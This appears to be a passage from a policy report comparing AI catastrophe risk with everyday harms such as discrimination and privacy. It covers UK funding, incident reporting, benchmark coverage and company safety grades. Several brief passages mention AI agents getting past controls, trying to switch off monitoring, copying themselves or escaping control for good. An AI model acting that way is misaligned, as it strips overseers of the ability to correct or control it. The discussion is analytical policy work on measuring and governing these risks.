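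Under the third rule, the state must stop refusing people what the law entitles them to, however much good the money could do elsewhere. She therefore fixes C first and then ranks the other two by expected deaths. The rule is harder to apply if some of B's deaths also breach a right, for example because a public hospital ignored warnings about its software. The rule then requires her to stop both violations, but she may have enough money to stop only one.

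The fourth rule needs more invented figures. Suppose £10 million would lower the probability of A by one part in 100,000, preventing 80 expected deaths. The same sum would prevent 500 deaths from B or 100,000 wrongful refusals from C. To compare deaths with refusals, she decides that one death is as bad as 1,000 refusals. B then scores 500,000, C scores 100,000 and A scores 80,000. If the money lowered A's probability by one part in 10,000 instead, A would score 800,000 and come first. She has no good way to tell which reduction is right. Supporters of the third rule would also say she should never have set an exchange rate between deaths and refusals.

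### How unlikely must extinction be?

A causes 1,600 times as many expected deaths as B. The two would be equal in expected deaths if A's probability were 1,600 times lower, at 0.0000625 per cent per decade, or one in 1.6 million. This break-even probability would be lower still if we also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

This helps people who worry about extinction, because a critic who thinks A is a thousand times less likely than the invented figure should still rank it above B under this rule. But estimates for an event nobody has observed can easily differ by more than 1,600-fold. Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is over 160,000 times the probability at which A and B tie.

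Waiting for data won't resolve the disagreement, because nobody would be left to record an extinction, and a low risk would take too long to confirm. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* trials pass without an event, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its probability per trial is below 3/*n*. Ruling out a probability of 0.1 per cent per decade would therefore take 3,000 decades without extinction, or 30,000 years. Showing that the probability is below the tie would take 48 million years, and AI would have to stay equally dangerous the whole time.

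People therefore break the question into steps. Suppose extinction requires that someone builds a capable enough system, that it pursues a harmful goal, that it escapes control for good, and that it then kills everyone. If each step has an 18 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 0.1 per cent. If each has just under a 3 per cent chance, the total is roughly at the tie. Researchers can learn something about the early steps from experiments, and the break-in at Hugging Face has some bearing on the third. But the last step has never happened, and a sensible person could estimate its chance at 18 per cent or 3 per cent.

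### What Britain spends

Britain's published figures allow a rough comparison between the AI Security Institute and the regulators that deal with everyday harms. The institute's parent department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. A year later the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for the money. If it covered the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have about £100 million a year.

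The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in Britain. In February 2026, its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to do its job (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She described this as a 35 per cent cut and said she expected only a small cost-of-living rise in the coming year.

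| Body | Budget | Staff | What the money has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £60m planned for 2026/27, before the extra £120m | Not in the budget plans | Advanced AI |
| EHRC | £17.1m a year, with a small rise expected in 2026/27 | Fewer than 250 in March 2025 | All equality and human-rights work, including unequal pay and disability |
| Ofcom | No AI figure given to the committee | About 100 technology experts and 60 AI specialists | Broadcasting, post, telecoms and an estimated 150,000 online services |
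| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | No AI figure given to the committee | No figure given to the committee | Personal data across the whole economy |

The EHRC's headcount comes from the Gender pay gap service's *The Commission for Equality and Human Rights*, and the others come from the February hearing. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's main consumer regulator, didn't give evidence there, so the comparison is of little use for judging ordinary consumer harm.

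The institute's planned budget for AI alone is about three and a half times the EHRC's entire budget. This ratio doesn't measure how important ministers think extinction is relative to equality. Testing advanced models requires expensive computers and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, and much of the institute's work concerns crime, cyberattacks and the social effects of chatbots. Ofcom and the ICO also get much of their income from fees that organisations pay.

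Stephenson's examples better show what the EHRC could do with more money. The commission paid for the case of an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software, which was less accurate with Black faces, failed to recognise him. She said he couldn't have afforded to go to court himself. She also described how the tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases she cited, the claimant hadn't left permanently. Some had come home through Ireland, and the data missed their return. This is a small, real example of Risk C. Social security is one of the areas where she said the EHRC would do more if it had the money.

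The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future capacity before its last spending review, but Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that nobody had talked to the EHRC about this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had already told the committee that Britain's regulators lacked the resources to deal with AI, and that recruitment and benefits had no regulator of their own (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025).

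The autumn 2026 Budget widened the difference. techUK's *Budget Bytes* counts more than £415 million for AI security, including the institute's £120 million, £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. Professional Security's *Budget comments* mentions another £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents. Neither lists new money for the EHRC or the ICO, though both are summaries and may have omitted smaller sums. The Treasury did set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, one of the harms voters worry about most.

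Companies' contributions followed a similar pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The face value probably overstates their cost, since they are giving away their own product. Credits are also much more useful to a scientist analysing pathogens than to a lawyer representing a delivery driver.

### Research money by type of risk

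Public research budgets are hard to divide by type of risk. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Much of this isn't about risk. The announcement's examples of existing work include a system that finds faults on the railway and another that helps researchers analyse brain scans. The £1.6 billion figure doesn't separate work on preventing catastrophe from work on discrimination or privacy.

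The AI Security Institute has put more than £15 million into grants for outside research. Its first Challenge Fund, worth £5 million, opened in March 2025 for work on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. A researcher studying whether hospital software fails could have applied for that money, and her results might help patients now as well as reduce the risk of a larger disaster.

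Most philanthropic figures are promises of future spending. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, with priorities such as democracy, rights and workers. In October 2025, a partly overlapping group promised $500 million over five years for a programme that also covers education and culture. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months.

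Dividing one of these sums by another would be misleading because the $500 million covers five years and includes projects that have little to do with preventing harm, while the $40 million was for a single call for proposals by a funder that also makes other AI grants. Still, the figures are evidence that some wealthy funders care about AI's effects on democracy and rights.

A proper comparison would need each funder's actual payments, sorted by the harm each project is meant to reduce. Nobody seems to have published an up-to-date total of that kind. Another large gap would be the missing data on what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Some grants would also be hard to sort, because one technique can reduce several kinds of harm.

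### Has money moved from one harm to the other?

There is no good public evidence that concern about catastrophe has taken money away from work on everyday harms, or the other way round. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is the most obvious candidate for having lost money this way, but its budget stopped growing in 2012, eleven years before the AI Safety Institute opened. The EHRC's *Strategic plan 2025 2028 large print version* dates the decline to 2010. Hardly any ministers had heard of superintelligence when the freeze began, so concern about it can't explain the freeze.

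The institute's money also comes from a department's research budget that doesn't fund the EHRC, so closing the institute wouldn't automatically give equality lawyers more money. The planned £240 million for 2026 to 2030 is about 0.4 per cent of that £58.5 billion budget.

Regulators were short of money for AI while the institute was new. Before the 2024 election, a House of Commons committee said the £10 million that the Conservative government had given them for AI was "clearly insufficient", Tech Monitor reported. The government was therefore funding both the institute and the regulators, but it gave the institute more.

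The clearest change in priorities is at the institute, which tested language models for class bias in 2023 and stopped treating bias as part of its job in 2025. This may have moved some researchers' time to other work. Working out how much money moved with them would require figures for the institute's spending by subject before and after the change.

Critics can make a stronger complaint about opportunity cost. The new £120 million would pay for the whole EHRC for seven years at its current budget. But the EHRC might not have got the money otherwise. The same Budget gave the army £400 million for drones, and a chancellor unconcerned about AI risk might have added the £120 million to that instead of spending it on tackling discrimination.

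### Measures that serve both

Some policies would help with both kinds of harm, so officials can support them without agreeing on which is worse. Incident reporting is probably the easiest. British organisations must already tell the ICO within 72 hours about leaks of personal data that put people at risk. If an AI agent causes such a leak, the ICO can use the logs to see whose details got out, and the new agent unit can use them to work out how the system got past its controls. The two offices would only need a rule requiring them to share the report, though deciding what they should count as an incident is harder.

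Outside audits could work in a similar way. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, compared AI with medicines, which also do a lot of good and can do a lot of damage. Medicines regulators look for rare fatal reactions as well as common side effects before they let a company sell a drug. An AI auditor with early access to a model could check both whether it helps people make nerve agents and whether it gives worse answers in Welsh.

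None of the three regulators at the February hearing can refuse approval for a new AI product, but the ICO's William Malcolm said that new legislation would let it demand technical reports from independent experts and make the company pay. That would spare a poorly funded regulator some of the cost. The ICO can still act only where a company processes personal data, so a model's knowledge of chemistry falls outside its remit.

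Whistleblower protection helps most when the evidence is inside a company. An engineer might know that managers have ignored an agent's attempts to switch off monitoring, or that they have hidden a test showing that hiring software marks women down. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, so it would help her in the first case, but in the second she would have to rely on other laws. People who worry about catastrophe would lose almost nothing if the protection were extended, and an employee who isn't sure how serious a problem is wouldn't have to classify it before reporting it.

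Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, is also useful to both sides. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems and are often smaller and less able to find faults. If developers had to pay, they would have a reason to look for both bias and dangerous capabilities before release.

At present, victims may not know where to seek redress. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told the committee in 2025 about a Norwegian man who asked a chatbot about himself. It named his town and falsely claimed that he had murdered two of his children. According to Fong, the company offered little help when the man complained, so he took legal action.

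Liability works less well as the harm gets larger. If a company worth £500 billion releases a model that causes £5 trillion in damage, the victims can't recover more than the company has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company no more reason to prevent that disaster than one a tenth as big. Compulsory insurance would help in some cases, but after extinction nobody would be left to sue. This is why people who fear the largest disasters usually want rules that apply before a model is released, in addition to liability.

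### Where the two agendas conflict

The most immediate conflict is over evaluators' time. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, told the committee in 2025 that she didn't think British regulators had the skills to regulate AI. If ten engineers have two weeks with a model before its release, the days they spend trying to make it copy itself leave fewer for checking its advice on welfare benefits. The two kinds of test need different specialists but the same engineers to build and run them. More money would help only gradually, because evaluators take years to train and companies can usually pay them more.

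Parliament's time is also limited. Birtwistle told the committee that the government had described its promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that the consultation on the bill was running late. A bill like that could deal with future loss of control and still leave a jobseeker with no regulator to complain to. Governments seldom return to a subject soon after legislating on it, so her problem might then wait for years.

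The committee proposes a single bill that covers both. That would attract more supporters but also more opponents, because an employer with no view on superintelligence may object strongly to rules about monitoring staff. Mondaq describes the separate bill on superintelligence as the latest in a series of private members' bills on AI. A short bill on one danger is easier to write, but without the government's support it is unlikely to get enough parliamentary time.

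The dispute over open models, which anyone can download and modify, is about more than whether outsiders can check them for bias. A small firm can adapt an open model to a language the developer neglected, but a criminal can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Supervised access would let researchers run thousands of tests without downloading the model, but it wouldn't help the small firm, which needs its own copy.

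Surveillance may be the hardest case, because the safeguard against one harm directly causes the other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them want to make a biological weapon. The company scans every conversation with software that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. The software will flag 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones, and staff will then have to read their private conversations.

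An official who minimises expected deaths might accept that, since one pathogen could kill millions. A human-rights lawyer would ask whether something less intrusive would work, such as keeping the most dangerous material out of the model's training data so that it has less to reveal. She would also worry about how the scanning system might be used later. According to Computer Weekly, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, warned the committee in November 2025 that a system built for one purpose could easily be used for another. Software that looks for terrorists could also find people who have told a chatbot they work while claiming benefits.

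Human rights can conflict with each other as well as with efforts to prevent catastrophe. Malcolm told the committee that companies can sometimes increase bias by collecting less personal data, because it is hard to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity. Equality and privacy are both human rights, so an official who spent the entire budget on protecting them would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

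## How does a broader agenda change what is measured?

If AI safety only means preventing catastrophe, most of the available evidence comes from testing models. A broader agenda that also covers discrimination, fraud and self-harm requires officials to know what happens to people once a model is in use, which they can't learn from testing the model alone. They therefore need more kinds of measurement, and the results can't be combined into a single number.

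### From three layers to four instruments

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early case for measuring more than the model. They sorted evaluations into three layers, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, testers check how often a system states falsehoods. At the human-interaction layer, researchers check whether people believe those falsehoods, which depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. At the systemic-impact layer, they look for effects on society as a whole, such as a loss of trust in the news, which partly depends on whether people have access to fact-checkers.

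They then listed every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of, up to 10 October 2023. Most tested only the model, and three quarters dealt with text. They found four for audio and none for video. Even the bias tests had gaps, as several covered only binary gender or skin colour and left out disability, religion and social class.

Researchers have since studied the outer layers more. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, measured people's opinions and donations as well as the AI's arguments. Governments have also adopted ways to assess a system's effect on rights, such as HUDERIA and the assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The table compares the four main instruments.

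| Instrument | What it observes | Unit of measurement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What a model can do when testers push it hard | Share of tasks completed, or how much better people do with the model's help | Whether anyone will use the ability, and abilities the testers fail to draw out |
| Safety benchmark | A model's answers to a fixed set of questions | Share of acceptable answers | How many people face the problem, and what happens to them afterwards |
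| Incident database | Harmful events that somebody reported | One incident, whatever its size | Unreported harm, and all the uses that went well |
| Rights impact assessment | A planned use in a particular setting | A rated risk to the rights of an identified group | Harms the assessors didn't foresee |

Capability evaluations and safety benchmarks both test the model, but they treat refusals differently. If a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, it passes that question on a safety benchmark. Someone running a capability evaluation would try to get round the refusal, because a criminal would too. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark and still have a dangerous ability.

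### ChatGPT and 1.2 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both a test score and an estimate from real use for suicide and self-harm. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader found that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimates that about 0.15 per cent of active users in a given week have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or ...".

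ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The number of people is therefore:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week

OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. ChatGPT's real failure rate with these 1.2 million suicidal people a week is therefore probably much lower than the 9 per cent found in the test. But even if it responded well to 99 per cent of them, it would respond badly to 12,000 people a week. At 99.9 per cent, the number would be 1,200.

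It also matters whether the rate refers to replies or to people. If each reply has a 99 per cent chance of being acceptable and errors are independent, someone who gets 20 replies has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of getting no bad ones. Real errors probably aren't independent. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

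The company also says it cut undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent, but it doesn't publish the rate it started from. A 65 per cent cut could be a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent, and the first leaves ten times as many undesired replies as the second.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Another psychiatrist might have judged some of the passes and failures in OpenAI's test differently.

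The 0.15 per cent is uncertain too, because software that looks for something rare can produce many false alarms. Suppose 0.1 per cent of users, or 800,000 people, really showed such signs. If the software caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged just 0.06 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 480,000 wrongly, which adds up to the same 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, and says its estimates may change materially.

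None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people confide in ChatGPT because they are already desperate, just as most people who call a suicide helpline are presumably at risk before they call. OpenAI measured what its model said, but not what happened to users afterwards. To find out how ChatGPT affects people, researchers would need to compare groups, for instance users randomly given the old or new version, and follow them over time.

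The 1.2 million figure shows how many people might need the safeguards to work in a given week, which the test score can't measure because it would be 91 per cent whether ChatGPT had 800 users or 800 million.

### What counts as an incident

OpenAI can calculate a rate because it knows how many people use ChatGPT. People who count AI incidents worldwide usually don't have that number, and they don't all count the same events.

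The OECD's definition covers harm from an AI system's "development, use or malfunction", as techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) quotes it. An AI system that works as intended can therefore lead to an incident, for example when a fraudster uses it to imitate someone's daughter. The OECD published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) partly to prepare for a shared way of reporting incidents. The resulting framework, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, sets out 29 criteria for describing an event. Regulators in different countries can use them to compare cases, but each government still decides how to respond.

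The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, whether the AI system leads to them directly or indirectly. The part about rights doesn't include the word "serious", so on the text alone, one unlawful refusal of a loan could count even though a minor injury would not.

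Companies send their legally required reports to the authorities, so public counts come mostly from the news. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a public archive. From February through April 2026, its editors added 109 incidents, numbered 1362 to 1470, though not all of them happened in those months (AI Incident Database, 2026). The editor had been searching news and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe and the Balkans for cases the database had missed. Searching a new region more thoroughly raises the count even if nothing has changed there. The OECD says its AI Incidents Monitor also draws on public sources. The monitor therefore probably misses many of the same events.

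Reporting bias in the database favours harms that journalists can see. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses language models to sort the database's records by type, as described in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It finds that about half the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. These systems may not cause half of all the harm from AI, because a reporter can watch a fake video and show it to readers, but a family whose benefits have stopped may never learn that software was involved. Slides on the same data, published by NIST, include the warning that "most incidents of harm from AI are not reported!"

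Incident counts also don't measure how many people were harmed, because one incident number can cover a single fake video or a scandal with tens of thousands of victims, like the Dutch one.

Trends in reported incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how much people use AI and what share of incidents gets reported. Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that reports of AI-related incidents had risen 50 per cent year on year. If people used AI twice as much over the same period, reported incidents per use fell by a quarter. If journalists went from covering 2 per cent of incidents to covering 3 per cent, reports would rise by half with no change in harm. Driverless cars are an exception because operators can report crashes per mile, but nobody knows how many deepfakes people made last year.

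Even so, incident reports are useful for some purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several, including finding new risks, preventing repeat failures and estimating risks for insurers. A single well-documented case can reveal a new kind of harm, even in a biased collection. But an insurer needs a rate, which the public databases can't provide.

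### What benchmarks cover

Researchers need a list of what they could measure to find the gaps in these measurements. The longest is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its fourth version, from December 2025, has more than 1,700 coded entries, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). MIT's researchers took the entries from published lists of AI risks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from discrimination and fraud to misaligned AI. They have also worked with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to match more than 1,000 laws and policy documents to risk categories, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes.

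Some of the repository's 1,700 entries describe the same danger. If five reports each mention biased hiring, it may have five entries for it, so the total partly reflects what people choose to write about. The repository is more useful for checking what other lists leave out. When it launched in 2024, MIT CSAIL reported that even the most thorough existing framework omitted about 30 per cent of the risks the researchers had found across all the frameworks.

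In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked what popular benchmarks cover against a much shorter list of 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies from the EU's Code of Practice. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, which consists of exam-style questions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that agreed best with the experts, then labelled the rest.

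The table gives some of the results. A question could count under several headings, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The right-hand column averages the six benchmarks so that the biggest ones don't dominate the result.

| What the questions bear on | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
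| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Misalignment with human intentions | 813 | 0.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading oversight, self-copying or self-improvement, and AI research | 0 | 0% |

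Prandi and colleagues also grouped the headings to match the four risks that developers who sign the Code must assess. By their count, 88.2 per cent of the questions cover harmful manipulation, 1.7 per cent weapons of mass destruction, 0.8 per cent cyberattacks and 0.4 per cent loss of control.

The first of these percentages is far too high. It is a sum of labels, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice. Most of the total comes from "making things up", and a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question counts as that. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, are directly about manipulation. The figure for loss of control is also inflated, since 813 of its 844 questions come under misalignment. Prandi and colleagues say that most of those test whether a model knows ethical theories, and a model could answer such questions correctly and still copy itself to another computer.

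Some choices exaggerate the gaps, however. The MMLU questions appear to include nearly 100,000 practice items for training models, since the test itself has only about 14,000. These practice items make up half of the collection. Prandi and colleagues also left out SecureBio, a set of biology tests that they list as used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the low figure for weapons less surprising. Their check on the labelling doesn't help much with rare subjects either. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern such weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so it couldn't show whether Gemini recognises them.

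*Bench-2-CoP* also doesn't cover confidential tests or those of government institutes, such as the UK institute's 50 tasks on whether a model can copy itself. The paper shows that the public benchmarks companies most often cited in 2025 were mostly about everyday failings, which would be surprising if fear of extinction had taken over the field. But they covered those failings rather narrowly. BBQ, which supplied 96.4 per cent of the bias questions, tests nine characteristics, such as race and gender, from a mainly Western point of view.

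The gaps matter because developers work to improve the scores people look at. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, says that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development. OpenAI's figure rose from 77 to 91 per cent after the company defined the behaviour it wanted, measured it and trained for it, which no developer can do for a harm it doesn't measure.

### Two harms that are hard to measure

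An incident database would have no entries for extinction whether the risk was large or tiny. The risk is also hard to estimate from smaller accidents. Aviation investigators learn a lot from near misses, but they have many real crashes to compare them with. Nobody knows how many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, if any, would precede a permanent loss of control.

The incidents in the databases are also mostly the wrong kind for measuring extinction risk. In the category for failures of AI systems, the overwhelming majority involve a lack of capability or robustness, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. People who fear extinction worry instead about systems that are too capable. As models improve, failures from lack of capability could become rarer while the danger from highly capable systems grows, and someone who looked only at the totals would think AI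 was getting safer.

For existential risk, then, capability evaluations are the main evidence, even though they can miss a dangerous ability.

Harms to human rights, by contrast, happen all the time, but a test of a model usually can't detect them, because whether something breaches a right depends on who used the system, what the law allowed and whether the person could appeal. SecurityBrief UK describes an attempt by an organisation called Aithos to test for such breaches by putting models into situations governed by EU law. In one, a model steered an ill user toward a 30-year financial product. Aithos says each legal provision it tested was broken by a majority of the models, though not necessarily the same ones each time.

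The results are worrying for companies that assume a popular model is lawful to use. But some of the tests involved inferring people's emotions, which the AI Act bans only in workplaces and schools. Aithos can test whether a model will infer emotions, but whether that breaks the law depends on the setting.

A rights impact assessment starts with the setting, so it can address such questions. It is weak as a measurement because its results are written answers and ratings. You can't average them, and one council's "moderate risk" may be another's "severe". The results are also forecasts, which somebody ought to check. If a council predicted that its housing chatbot would rarely mislead anyone, it could compare that forecast after six months with the error rate in each language and the number of complaints. The 12 per cent error rate for the minority language would show that the forecast was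 wrong.

### Grading the companies

Some organisations put both kinds of harm on one scorecard. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

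| Company | Overall | Current Harms | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Of the two right-hand columns, Current Harms covers benchmark scores, privacy, watermarks, military use and how companies responded to serious incidents. Existential Safety covers plans, internal monitoring and research for systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI's C for Current Harms and D+ for Existential Safety therefore mean that the experts thought more of its record on current harms than of its preparations for existential risk. The grades don't mean that it is more likely to cause extinction than to mislead a customer.

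A good grade for Current Harms does not mean that few people get hurt. The Future of Life Institute admits that the domain "likely understates the true scope of harm", because it leaves out much that is hard to measure, such as effects on education and people's ability to think for themselves. The domain also omits most of what a human-rights body would look for, such as whether people wronged by a system can get a remedy.

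Averaging the six domains equally gives catastrophic risk more weight than current harms. Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety are mainly about catastrophic risk and together make up half of the overall grade, while Current Harms makes up a sixth. Current Harms has nine indicators and Existential Safety has only four. If the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, which they were not required to do, each Existential Safety indicator would count for more than twice as much as each Current Harms indicator.

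The weighting affects the ranking. Meta comes fourth overall but scores lower on Current Harms than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. If that domain counted for half of the total and the other five shared the rest equally, both would overtake Meta. The top three companies would remain the top three, so their lead depends less on how someone weighs extinction against everyday harm.

The institute's own views also affect the grades. One of the ten indicators for Information Sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Only five of the nine companies did, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Apart from the survey, the grades depend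 largely on published material, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little.

The biggest assumption in averaging the domain grades is that one domain can make up for another. A company can partly offset weak plans for controlling a dangerous system by publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot. If each company's overall grade were its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. But that rule isn't neutral either. Existential Safety is the lowest or joint-lowest domain for all nine companies, so progress on bias or privacy alone wouldn't raise any company's grade.
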